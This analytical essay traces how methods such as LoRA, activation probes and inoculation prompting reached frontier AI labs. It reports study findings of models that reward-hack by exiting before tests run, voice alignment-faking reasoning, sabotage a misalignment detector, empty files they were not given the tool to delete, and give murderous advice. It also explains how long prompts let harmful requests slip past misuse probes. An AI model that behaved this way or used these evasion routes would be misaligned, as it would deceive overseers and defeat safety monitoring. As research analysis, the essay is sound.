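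*LoRA Without Regret*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes when LoRA matches full fine-tuning. Its lead author, John Schulman, was also the first author of the paper that introduced PPO. The experiments used Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, and mostly measured how well the models predicted the example answers rather than how well they performed tasks. High-rank LoRA learned as quickly as full fine-tuning. Lower ranks kept up at first, then fell behind as the adapters ran out of capacity.

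One condition is that LoRA is applied to all the layers, especially the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a network's weights. The original LoRA experiments adapted only attention matrices. In the new tests, attention-only LoRA at rank 256 did worse than feed-forward-only LoRA at rank 128, although both trained about 250 million weights. Biderman and colleagues had also found that attention-only LoRA did worse.

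The other main condition for LoRA to match full fine-tuning is enough capacity for the data. At rank 256, LoRA has roughly 640 million trainable weights in Llama 2 7B, so continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens amounted to about 31 tokens per trainable weight. Thinking Machines agrees that LoRA falls behind when the data exceeds its capacity. On general instruction data, which needs much less capacity, both groups found that LoRA could match full fine-tuning.

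Results for instruction tuning on code are harder to reconcile with the company's rule of thumb. Rank 64 gives Llama 2 7B about 160 million LoRA weights, more than twice the number of tokens in the code examples, so it should have been enough. But Biderman and colleagues found a clear gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The different measures may explain this, since two models can predict example programs equally well and still differ in how often the programs they write work. The rule looks too optimistic for demanding coding tasks.

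LoRA compares best with full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems and found that even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million weights to store that information.

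By the same reasoning, the company predicted that LoRA could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned from about 5.3 million attempts. The company didn't test this on a model as large as R1-Zero, and it had a commercial interest in the result through Tinker.

Training speed depends on the software as well as the method. For each token, full fine-tuning of an N by N matrix takes about 3N² multiplications, and a third of these work out how each weight should change. LoRA skips that third and adds 6NR for an adapter of rank R. With N = 4,096 and R = 32, it needs about 68% as many multiplications. But Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA tended to train more slowly than full fine-tuning in standard software with the same batch size. LoRA can also lose accuracy with large batches, and Thinking Machines found that raising the rank didn't help.

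LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce different models even when their test scores are equal. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods change the structure of the weights differently. They also found that when both methods fitted the new task equally well, LoRA usually forgot less of the original training, but it could forget more if the learning rate was too high.

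These results fit how companies use LoRA, since it often works as well as full training on the small datasets that many customers have. Microsoft was already using LoRA on Azure in May 2024, when Biderman and colleagues published their results.

### How much individual pretraining methods gain

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), mainly from MIT, measured the benefit of several common pretraining choices in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time and compared how much computing each version needed to reach the same prediction error. A gain of 2 means the older choice needed twice as much computing. The figures below are from a version revised in 2026.

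| Older choice | Newer choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm after each block | RMSNorm before each block | 1.87 |
| SGD, a simpler optimizer | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Fixed wave patterns for word order | Rotary embedding | 1.44 |
| GeLU activation function | SwiGLU activation function | 1.17 |
| LayerNorm before each block | RMSNorm before each block | 1.09 |
| Adam | AdamW | Negligible |

RMSNorm and AdamW are among the academic methods in Barnett's catalogue. Compared with their closest predecessors, RMSNorm saved little compute in this test and AdamW saved almost none, yet Meta used both in LLaMA.

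Labs can have good reasons to adopt a method that saves few calculations. Gundlach and colleagues note that RMSNorm can make training more stable. FlashAttention saves time by moving less data, so it would show no gain on their measure even though Meta adopted it within nine months.

The gains also overlap. The team built an older-style transformer by reversing four changes: the activation function, the normalization, the encoding of word order and the learning-rate schedule. Based on the product of the separate gains, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but it measured only 1.33 times as efficient. Another way of comparing the same models gave 2.7, still below the prediction. Some of the apparent benefit of each new component probably comes from how well it works with the other new components.

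### Why small tests can mislead a lab

For most of the changes in the study, the gain was roughly the same at every size tested. The main exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient at a fairly high prediction error, and 29 times as efficient at a lower error that took more computing to reach. Extending the trend to the largest training runs of 2017 gives about a 77-fold gain.

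The estimates for later years are much less certain. Gundlach and colleagues trained no transformer larger than 29 million parameters and extrapolated their results to the computing budgets of 2023. They estimated that all the innovations they considered together made training 3,360 times as efficient since LSTMs. If the two trends are fixed at the small end of the experiments, changing the measured difference between them by 25% in either direction moves that total to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860.

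A small university test can therefore make a good method look bad. Suppose a method needs twice as much computing as its rival in a small experiment, but its efficiency relative to the rival triples with each 100-fold increase in computing. With 10,000 times the computing, it would be 4.5 times as efficient as the rival. Researchers who could run only the small experiment would probably abandon the method, and a lab reading their results would have little reason to try it.

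Small tests can also make a method look too good. A lab may already use something that brings much of the same benefit, and the baseline may have been poorly tuned. For example, tuning the batch size and other settings can considerably shrink the gap between SGD and AdamW. Problems may appear only in larger runs, as they did with Muon.

A lab can reduce both risks by testing a method at several model sizes before using it in a major run. This gives well-funded developers an advantage in recognizing good methods as well as in inventing them. A university's results may therefore lead a lab to run its own tests without settling whether to use the method in its next model.

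### From performance to a lab's reasons

Controlled comparisons can show which method did better with particular models, data and settings, but not why a lab chose one. A lab may have chosen a method because of a private test, a tight deadline or code its engineers already had. Meta gave its reasons for preferring DPO to PPO, but it is unclear whether DPO worked better for a model the size of Llama 3 or Meta had not found the adjustments that made PPO work for Xu and colleagues.

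## Probes on model activations in deployed systems

A probe runs alongside a finished model and converts its activations into a warning score, usually to catch misuse. Unlike DPO or LoRA, it doesn't change the model's weights. The technique came from the Université de Montréal in 2016. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their research at Google DeepMind had informed the use of probes in Gemini. Anthropic and OpenAI documented their own probes that year.

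### The linear probe

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of activations, usually several thousand numbers long. A linear probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(harmful) = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ the same squeezing function as in the reward model's formula. Suppose a layer had only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 1.5, 0.5 and −2, and that b was −0.5. The total would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1, and the probability 73%.

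To train a probe, researchers run the model on texts labelled harmful or harmless, save the activations, and adjust w and b until the probe's predictions fit the labels.

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) studied image-recognition networks this way. They fitted a separate probe to each layer to find where the categories of image became easy to tell apart. Each probe gave an image one score per category. In the ResNet-50 network, the probe on the raw image got 99% of the validation images wrong. The probe halfway through got 77% wrong, and the one near the end got 31% wrong.

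The deeper layers of an image model arrange the information in an image into a form that a simple classifier can use, though they can't add to that information. Something similar happens in a language model, so a tiny probe can detect something as complicated as a request for help with a cyberattack because the large model has already done most of the processing.

Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers and made sure that measuring never influenced the network. They wanted to understand networks, find faults and track training progress. They did not propose using probes to police users.

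### From diagnosis to monitoring

Researchers later turned probes into safety monitors, and much of this work took place outside the big developers. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) came from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The team looked for deception in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained probes on simple examples, such as answers the model gave when told to be honest or to deceive, then tested them on more realistic cases in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests.

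The probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers when its threshold was set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat. The team still did not consider this good enough for a robust defence. A 1% false-alarm rate is high for live traffic, because if one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, the probe would raise about 100 false alarms for every deceptive answer it caught.

Other researchers worked on how to combine the thousands of scores a monitor can produce, since a language model has activations for every token and the monitor must reach a single verdict. The simplest design averages the scores. An attention probe takes a weighted average and learns which tokens to weight more heavily. It calculates the weights in the same way as a transformer's attention step, from a score q · yⱼ for each token, where q is a learned list of numbers and yⱼ is the list of activations for token j, which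 a small network may transform first. The values it averages are v · yⱼ, where v is another learned list. A probe can have several such pairs of lists, called heads, and add up their scores.

Kramár and colleagues trace the attention probe to a 2025 paper by Subhash Kantamneni and others, and the multi-head version to Stepan Shabalin and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI. The 2025 paper came partly from Google DeepMind, where co-author Neel Nanda worked. Nanda and another co-author, Joshua Engels, later worked on the Gemini probes, as did Bilal Chughtai, who co-wrote the Apollo study. This suggests that some of the knowledge reached Google with the people who had it.

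### Flagging requests for cyberattacks

The Google DeepMind team wanted to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. This is difficult because harmful requests closely resemble legitimate ones, such as a student asking how attackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017 or a programmer asking Gemini to check code for weaknesses.

False alarms are a serious problem because almost all users are harmless. To set the score at which a probe raises an alarm, the team gave a weight of 50 to the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to the rate of missed attacks, and 2 to the false-alarm rate on harmless security questions.

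If Google had used a second language model about as capable as Gemini to check every prompt, the cost of the service could have doubled. A probe adds little to that cost because it uses activations that Gemini already computes to answer the user. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier.

Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) gives a similar estimate. A probe that reads all the activations in a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

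### Why earlier designs failed on long inputs

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so an attacker can bury a short harmful request in a huge amount of harmless code. To test this, the team surrounded harmful requests with public software, creating prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The probe that takes a plain average missed 99.13% of the attacks.

Averaging a probe's scores across all tokens can hide a harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores +5 and every other token scores −1. In a 200-token prompt, the average is +2, and the probe raises an alarm. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for harmless code.

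Attention probes have a milder version of the same problem. Suppose one suspicious token gets 2,981 times the weight of an ordinary one. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens it has 75% of the total weight, but in one of 900,000 tokens it has only 0.3%. The attention probe missed 87.88% of the long attacks. (One passage in the paper blames false alarms instead, but in the team's results this probe raised none on long harmless prompts.)

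Kramár and colleagues' solution, called MultiMax, takes the highest-scoring token for each head:

score = sum over heads of the highest value of v · yⱼ

In the example with scores of +5 and −1, the highest score is 5 however long the prompt is. MultiMax missed only 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.76% of the long harmless prompts. A longer prompt creates more chances for one misleading token to trigger a false alarm. If each harmless token independently had a one in ten million chance of scoring too high, a 1,000-token prompt would trigger a false alarm 0.01% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt about 8.6% of the time.

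The team settled on a compromise design. It computes an attention-weighted average within every run of 10 consecutive tokens, then takes the highest average, so one odd token usually matters less.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
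| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

MultiMax solved the problem it was meant to solve but had a higher overall error than the attention probe, because the team weighted false alarms heavily. The ordinary attention probe also did well on long prompts once the team trained it on them. But that training cost 22 times as much, partly because the activations didn't fit in the memory of Google's chips. The selected probe came close to that performance after training only on short prompts.

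In 2025, an outside group, Alex McKenzie and colleagues, published the idea of taking the highest average over short runs of tokens. Google's team then combined this idea with the attention probe.

The team also searched for better probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 variants, and arrived at designs similar to MultiMax. The best one had an overall error of 2.53%, not significantly different from the selected probe's.

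### Combining a probe with a language model

None of the probes had a lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, although a caption in the paper says they outperformed language models. It is fairer to say that they performed comparably at a tiny fraction of the cost.

The combined system did better than either the probe or Flash alone. It passes prompts with very low probe scores and flags those with very high ones. Flash decides the cases in between, about 8% of inputs. The combination can beat both classifiers because they make different mistakes and the system uses Flash only where the probe is unreliable.

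The evidence for this improvement is fairly weak. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the team found the best setting by comparing results on the test data. According to the paper, a combined system costs about a fiftieth as much as Flash. But sending 8% of prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much if those prompts were of average length, so either the uncertain prompts were shorter than average or the two figures describe different settings.

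Determined attackers remain a problem for probes and language-model classifiers alike.

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings "informed the successful deployment of misuse mitigation probes in user-facing instances of Gemini", and they thank a separate group at Google for adding probes to the production system. They don't say which versions of Gemini have probes, when deployment began or which probe design is in use. The paper is good evidence that Google adopted probes, but it doesn't establish that Google adopted attention probes or MultiMax in particular.

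### Anthropic's cheap monitors

Anthropic turned to probes to reduce the cost of an existing safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described separate language models that screened prompts and answers for dangerous content, mainly about weapons. These classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude and raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

Later that year, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested less compute-intensive alternatives on prompts about biological weapons. Their best linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model, and added almost no compute. Using a probe as a first filter before a more compute-intensive classifier cut total compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. The team did not test its probes against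 people trying to evade them.

These researchers had already noticed that averaging fails on long inputs, so they kept a running score, in which each new token counts for half and everything before it for the other half, and used the highest value it reached. Google's team tried this method too. It missed only 1.73% of long cyberattack requests but flagged 13.55% of long harmless prompts and 75.41% of longer conversations that discussed security innocently. The method had worked for biological weapons, but it was far too sensitive for cyberattacks, where harmful and harmless requests look alike.

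*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, made three main changes. The probe reads every layer of the model instead of one. During training, its scores are averaged over 16 tokens, so a single spike matters less. The third change addresses conversations that turn harmful partway through. If two conversations begin with the same innocent text and the user asks for a weapon in only one, ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 50% on the shared opening, because the label "harmful" applies to the whole conversation. Anthropic weighted each token in proportion to exp(score), so tokens with low scores have little influence on training. The paper calls this "closely related" to a method from McKenzie's group.

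In the final system, the probe monitors every conversation as Claude writes its answer and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The verdict is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). The two work well together because their errors overlap less than those of two language-model classifiers.

| Anthropic system | Relative cost | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts | Live traffic refused |
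|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is the strongest result. Anthropic emphasizes that refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two systems just before the one with the probe had even lower refusal rates. The improvement in security is also uncertain. Hired attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate for the preceding system, they would have found one or two, so one discovery is not enough to conclude that the new system is safer.

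### What Anthropic and OpenAI have deployed

Anthropic's test on live traffic ran through December 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper calls it a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system scores real conversations without affecting them, so the test falls just short of documented adoption.

In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was deploying probes to flag potential misuse in real time, and Cyber Security News reported that the company had introduced six probes, all for cybersecurity, with Claude Opus 4.6.

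Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, which the company released to the public in June, describes a probe that screens all traffic for harmful cyber use and sends anything suspicious to a trained language-model classifier. The two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. If it is, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over on most interfaces. In tests with hacking tasks, these safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, though only after an average of 27 turns.

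Since June, Anthropic has also had Claude assess each conversation for misuse just after answering, as an additional layer of defence. Much like a probe, this saves compute because the model has already processed the conversation. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. The team credits several earlier works, including a 2025 post from the non-profit Redwood Research.

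OpenAI uses probes for a different purpose: to help monitor its own internal use of its models for unauthorized behaviour. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published by OpenAI in October, lists probes as "Layer 0" of the monitoring system. A model-based reviewer and automated investigators make up the later layers. The system is in use, but the publication doesn't show that OpenAI screens its customers' conversations with probes.

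Probe research also continues outside the labs. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect reward hacking. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the method's success.

### Interpretability in pre-release assessments

Developers can also examine activations before they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes several methods. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into many separate features. Steering adds a list of numbers to the activations to strengthen or weaken a concept, which lets researchers test whether that concept affects the model's behaviour. Anthropic also trained a model to describe activations in words.

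Anthropic applied some of these tools during training. It sampled transcripts, measured the highest activation of features linked to deception, reward hacking and other concerns, and flagged transcripts above the 99th percentile of a comparison set. In one flagged transcript, Anthropic had asked the model to delete some files but had accidentally left out the tool for deleting them. The model emptied the files instead, and a feature that Anthropic associates with guilt became active. Rewarding such behavior could teach a model to ignore restrictions.

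Anthropic sometimes corrected problems that this monitoring revealed, but it never used the activations as a direct training signal. The card doesn't give a reason. Training a model not to trigger a detector could teach it to evade the detector, which would make later measurements useless.

The June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes similar work. Anthropic looked for internal signs that the model recognized it was being tested, then suppressed them to see whether its behaviour changed. The company published the results with the release as part of its alignment assessment, but it is hard to tell how much they influenced the decision to release the model.

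The cards contain much less evidence of borrowing from outside. Anthropic attributes its methods for finding emotions and personality traits in activations to its own earlier research. It mentions a December 2025 paper by Adam Karvonen and colleagues on describing activations in words, but only to explain that its own training technique is different. Anthropic had already used its version when it published the Opus 4.6 system card two months after the paper, so the two groups may well have developed their techniques in parallel.

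### Why adoption took nine years

The lag from Alain and Bengio's paper to Google's report is nine years and three months. As usual, this is an upper limit.

Meta documented its use of FlashAttention after only nine months. A lab can try FlashAttention or probes without changing what its model would say, so the risk of damaging the model can't explain why probes took longer. The need for probes was the main thing that changed over the nine years. In 2016, no company had to screen requests from hundreds of millions of chatbot users. Even after chatbots arrived, a developer had little reason to build probes until it wanted to check all its traffic and found that language-model classifiers were expensive. Anthropic reported that expense in January 2025. A year later, both Anthropic and Google had published detailed probe systems.

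Access also limited outsiders' role. A university could invent the method and improve it on open models, and Apollo could develop probes on Llama because Meta had released the weights. But only the developer could deploy probes on Gemini or Claude, because outsiders can't read the models' activations or connect a probe to the live service. They also lack the traffic needed to measure false alarms in realistic conditions.

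The companies did some of the remaining engineering themselves. Google's work on million-token prompts depended on large amounts of computing, and both companies had to adapt probes to their own models and traffic. But the design Google selected combined two ideas that researchers had published in 2025. The lag from the first attention-probe paper, in February of that year, is only 11 months.

The Montréal paper's contribution is harder to determine. A probe that separates harmful from harmless text is a form of logistic regression, a standard statistical method much older than the paper, and engineers at a lab could easily have thought of applying it to activations. Google cites Alain and Bengio as the first to introduce linear probes, and Anthropic's technical paper also cites them. But Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, says only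 that the technique "builds on our interpretability research". A reader relying on that page alone would probably conclude that Anthropic developed the method in-house.

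## Outside findings in safety training

Probes monitor a finished model, but safety research can also change how a lab trains one. The fastest documented case is inoculation prompting, or asking for an unwanted behaviour in the training prompts. Less than two months after two teams published the method, Anthropic said it was using it to train Claude. The observation behind the method was nine months old and came from a non-profit that was studying something else.

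### The insecure-code finding

Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, was testing how much language models know about their own tendencies. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 simple coding requests with answers that each contained an unlabeled security flaw.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia. It also began to give alarming answers to questions unrelated to code. These included a wish to kill humans who were dangerous to it, and advice to a user tired of their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

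Betley's group published the result in February 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The effect was weaker in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4o mini didn't show it unless the researchers asked for code.

The control experiments were the most useful part for training. Owain Evans describes two of them in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the paper he co-wrote. In one, training on secure code caused no misalignment. In the other, the researchers kept the insecure answers but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code and gave a reason. One such request, reproduced in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), comes from someone validating a security scanner. Training on the rewritten requests also caused essentially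 no misalignment.

Evans tentatively suggests that each example makes the model slightly more malicious because a well-meaning assistant would rarely slip a flaw into a beginner's code, while a malicious one often would. Suppose a benign assistant does this 1% of the time and a malicious one 50%, and an observer initially thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the assistant is malicious. After two flawed answers, the observer should put the chance at about 71%. If the user had asked for the flaws, both kinds of assistant would have supplied them, so the observer's estimate wouldn't change. Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the example shows how the same answers can affect a model differently depending on what the user asked for.

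Within four months, OpenAI followed up on the finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which reproduced the effect and found that training on incorrect advice caused more misalignment than training on insecure code. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The paper also shows borrowing in the other direction, since Betley's group had adapted its coding data from a 2024 paper whose first author, Evan Hubinger, works at Anthropic.

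### How inoculation prompting works

Inoculation prompting turns the second control into a training method. Daniel Tan and Niels Warncke, who wrote the London-based paper with five others, had also worked on the insecure-code study. Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example in three datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. When tested without the instruction, the models showed almost no broad misalignment, though they had still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

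In a harmless example, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on correct mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in the training prompts. When they removed the instruction, the model answered in English, often still in capitals.

Wichers and colleagues studied models that cheat on programming tests, a problem closer to a lab's daily concerns. Suppose a training example asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and includes one test, in which the correct result for the list 3, 9, 4 is 9. The example answer cheats by returning 9 for every list. A model fine-tuned on many such answers learns to cheat. Inoculation prompting keeps the same answer but adds to the request that the code should "only work on the provided test case". The developer removes this instruction when deploying the model.

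Both teams think the method works because training on an example changes a model less if the model already assigned it a high probability. In fine-tuning, the loss for an answer is −ln P, where P is the probability that the model gives that answer. If the cheating answer has a probability of 2% under the ordinary request, the loss is 3.91. If the added sentence raises the probability to 80%, the loss falls to 0.22. Training then changes the weights much less, and what the model does learn is tied to a request for cheating.

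The evidence mostly supports this explanation. In four of the five cases that Wichers's team checked, prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training also tended to inoculate better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But the explanation is incomplete, because in the fifth case the prompts worked as inoculation even though none of them made the Qwen 2 model cheat before training.

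### Four settings and their limits

Wichers's team tested the method on small open models in four settings. In each, the training data combined a useful skill with an unwanted behavior.

| Task | Bad habit in the training data | Model | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Writing code that passes only the visible test | Qwen 2 7B and Mixtral | More correct solutions; with two of four prompts, Qwen did better than before training even though every example cheated |
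| Scoring restaurant reviews | Giving higher scores to reviews that mention ambience | Llama 3 8B | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Finding common divisors | Agreeing with the user, who was always right in training | Gemma 2B | Most prompts that treated the user as correct reduced false agreement, usually with a small loss of accuracy |
| Replying to Reddit posts | Being insulting as well as persuasive | Qwen 2 7B | Four of five prompts reduced harassment more than a safety instruction given only at test time |

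Small changes in wording could matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked in the divisor task, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. A developer also has to know what the bad habit is before training starts. In some settings the benefit seemed to shrink with longer training, and two of the six models became more willing to misbehave when a user asked them to.

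Neither team tested reinforcement learning. In the same month, a third group that included several members of Wichers's team applied a related technique to reinforcement learning. But nobody had yet published a test in a frontier lab's real training environments.

### Anthropic's test and its use in Claude

In RLVR, a model that fools the checking program still earns the reward, so Anthropic had a direct interest in what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of this in November 2025 that used programming environments from Claude's training. One of the available cheats was to end the program before the tests ran and return an exit code that signals success.

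The model that learned to cheat became misaligned in other ways. Half of its responses to simple questions such as "What are your goals?" contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model also built a weakened version of a tool for detecting misalignment. After standard RLHF, it behaved well in chat but stayed misaligned in programming contexts.

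Anthropic then changed one line of the training prompt to permit cheating. The paper reports that this reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. But Anthropic's summary for general readers describes the misaligned generalization as disappearing completely.

Openly inviting the model to cheat teaches it to cheat more often. Anthropic therefore recommended milder wording, which calls the request unusual and explains that the task is just to make the grading script pass. This prevented the wider misalignment equally well. When cheating was forbidden, a model that learned to cheat anyway ended up more misaligned.

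Anthropic added that it had started using inoculation prompting in training Claude. This barely counts as documented adoption. Anthropic didn't name a model or give results from a production run in the statement, so outsiders can't tell how much the method contributed to any version of Claude.

### Why adoption took weeks

The lag is under two months if measured from the October papers, or nine months if measured from the insecure-code control. Both are short compared with the lags for most methods in Barnett's catalogue.

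The method was unusually easy to try. An engineer can add a sentence to the training prompts without changing the learning algorithm, the reward or the chips, and can remove it as easily if the results are bad. Moonshot, by comparison, had to rewrite parts of Muon before using it to train a large model. Anthropic also already had the problem of models finding ways to cheat in its environments, and blocking every possible cheat is difficult.

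The third reason is that Anthropic staff were involved before publication. The two Anthropic employees on Wichers's team, Fabien Roger and Samuel Marks, advised the project and helped write the paper. Tan and colleagues also thank Marks for feedback, so he probably knew about both papers before they were published.

That makes this a weak example of a purely outside method reaching a lab. Anthropic may have been trying the technique internally before October, in which case the true lag would be negative. Apollo Research's work with OpenAI on covert behaviour is similarly hard to classify as inside or outside work.

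The outside contribution was still substantial. Truthful AI's group ran the original control, and Tan's group showed that inoculation could prevent broad misalignment. But two teams developed the same method at almost the same time, which suggests it was fairly easy to find once the insecure-code result was public.

### Where inoculation prompting fails

The most detailed criticism comes from *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which found that inoculation can hide misalignment instead of removing it. Four of its five authors had worked on the insecure-code paper that started this line of research.

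The researchers first returned to the control in which users ask for insecure code. GPT-4.1 models trained on that data gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they placed the same questions within text about preparing class materials, the rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%. GPT-4o, one of the models in the original study, reached only 0.3%, which may partly explain why the problem went unnoticed.

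Inoculated models had the same weakness. After training on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, GPT-4.1 could become misaligned under an innocent instruction such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The instruction did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

The most extreme result came from training models on 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used a particular format. When training included the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models gave that name at most 1% of the time. But using the prompt again after training raised the rate to nearly 100%, and models told never to adopt unexpected characters still gave the name a substantial share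 of the time. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, so the size of the problem is hard to predict.

Anthropic's use of the method may be less vulnerable, because its models learn from their own answers and write out their reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues imitated the first condition by training GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers it had written itself. Restoring the inoculation prompt then produced misaligned answers about 12% of the time, compared with about 22% after training on another model's answers. Similar but harmless prompts produced none. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped, but neither change removed the problem completely, and training on a model's own answers did not help Qwen3-32B much.

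Other remedies have the same weakness. GPT-4o trained on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat looked almost perfectly aligned in standard tests, but it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings. A lab choosing between imperfect methods could therefore still reasonably choose inoculation.

Later papers treat the restored prompt as a trigger to detect or disarm:

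- *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a further round of training in which the model sees the inoculation prompt again and learns to answer as it would without it.
- *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves inoculation to an earlier stage of training and uses an invented word as the cue. Every prompt containing the word increased misalignment, and negating the prompt often failed to prevent this.
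- *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that best revive the bad behaviour produce activations close to those of the inoculation prompt. Developers might be able to use this to find dangerous prompts before release.

Short prompts can also be too vague to work against subtle cheating. In follow-up fine-tuning experiments with more realistic cheats, a general invitation to cheat did little to prevent misalignment. It took a long prompt adapted from the instructions for generating the training data to prevent it. Needing such a detailed prompt makes the method much less appealing, since a developer who can describe the cheating that fully might be able to correct the reward instead.

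### Continued use in 2026

It is unclear whether Anthropic still uses inoculation prompting. In April 2026, Dubiński's group cited the November 2025 paper as evidence that the method had reached frontier models. A month later, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) described how Anthropic had changed its safety training since Claude 4. It highlighted three techniques, none of them inoculation prompting: training Claude to advise users on ethical dilemmas, training it on documents about its constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and adding tools to its safety exercises.

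Inoculation prompting is not among the three. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic dropped it, because the account is mainly about models that blackmail people or sabotage work in fictional dilemmas, which is a different problem from cheating on coding tasks.

One of Anthropic's experiments in that account is almost the reverse of inoculation prompting. The researchers gave Claude extra instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, collected its answers, and removed the instructions before training on them. Training on ordinary good answers had reduced misaligned behaviour from 22% to 15%. With the best set of instructions, the rate fell to about 3%. In both methods, the difference between the training prompt and the prompt used elsewhere affects how the model behaves by default.

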